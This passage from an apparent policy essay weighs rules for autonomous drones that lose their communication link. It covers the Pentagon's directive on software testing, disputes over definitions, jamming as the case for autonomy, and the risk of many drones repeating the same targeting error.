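The directive also required new tests after any change to a weapon's software, to check that the change had not weakened its critical safety features. Civil regulators could usefully require similar tests of contingency plans, since an update to the navigation software may change what a drone does when it loses its link.

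Officials still disagree about where to draw the line between the two kinds of weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for an update to the definitions and warns that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The disagreement matters because a weapon's label can determine whether it has to stop choosing targets when it loses contact. It may soon matter more because the Pentagon is planning a new command. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported on the plans on 2 December 2026, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

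#### Jamming and the argument for autonomy

The main military argument for letting weapons choose targets while out of contact is that an enemy will try to jam their links. If a weapon has to stop whenever it loses contact, a cheap transmitter can defeat an expensive aircraft. People are also too slow to approve each shot against many incoming missiles.

A weapon can still attack a target that someone selected before the jamming began, which weakens the first part of this argument. Suppose an enemy jams 60 of 100 armed drones, and operators have already selected targets for 40 of those 60. A rule against choosing new targets would prevent only the other 20 from attacking. It would prevent many more attacks if the targets move or hide, since operators then can't select them in advance.

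Critics reply that such a weapon would let the enemy decide when human supervision ends. An enemy could jam the link when the drones were over a town or close to friendly troops. Operators also could not call the weapons back after a surrender or ceasefire. Supporters can answer that armies already use weapons they cannot recall, such as mines, which the 2012 directive did not cover. Unlike a mine, which stays in place, a drone that hunts for targets can endanger a large area.

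Critics also worry about many weapons making the same mistake. If each of the 20 drones has a 2% chance of choosing a civilian vehicle, a raid will average 0.4 wrongful attacks. If their errors are independent, a raid will almost never have more than three wrongful attacks. But if all 20 run the same software and it mistakes a local type of bus for a military lorry, they may all attack buses on the same day.

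Tight limits on time, area and type of target would reduce these dangers without requiring a link. They would also remove some of the military advantage, since a weapon that can search only one valley for ten minutes will miss targets in the next. Where civilians may be present, a ban on choosing new vehicles or people to attack while out of contact seems the safer rule, because nobody can correct the weapon's choice and the harm is irreversible. The case for autonomy is stronger for defence against missiles at sea, where there is little time to decide and few civilian objects look like the target.
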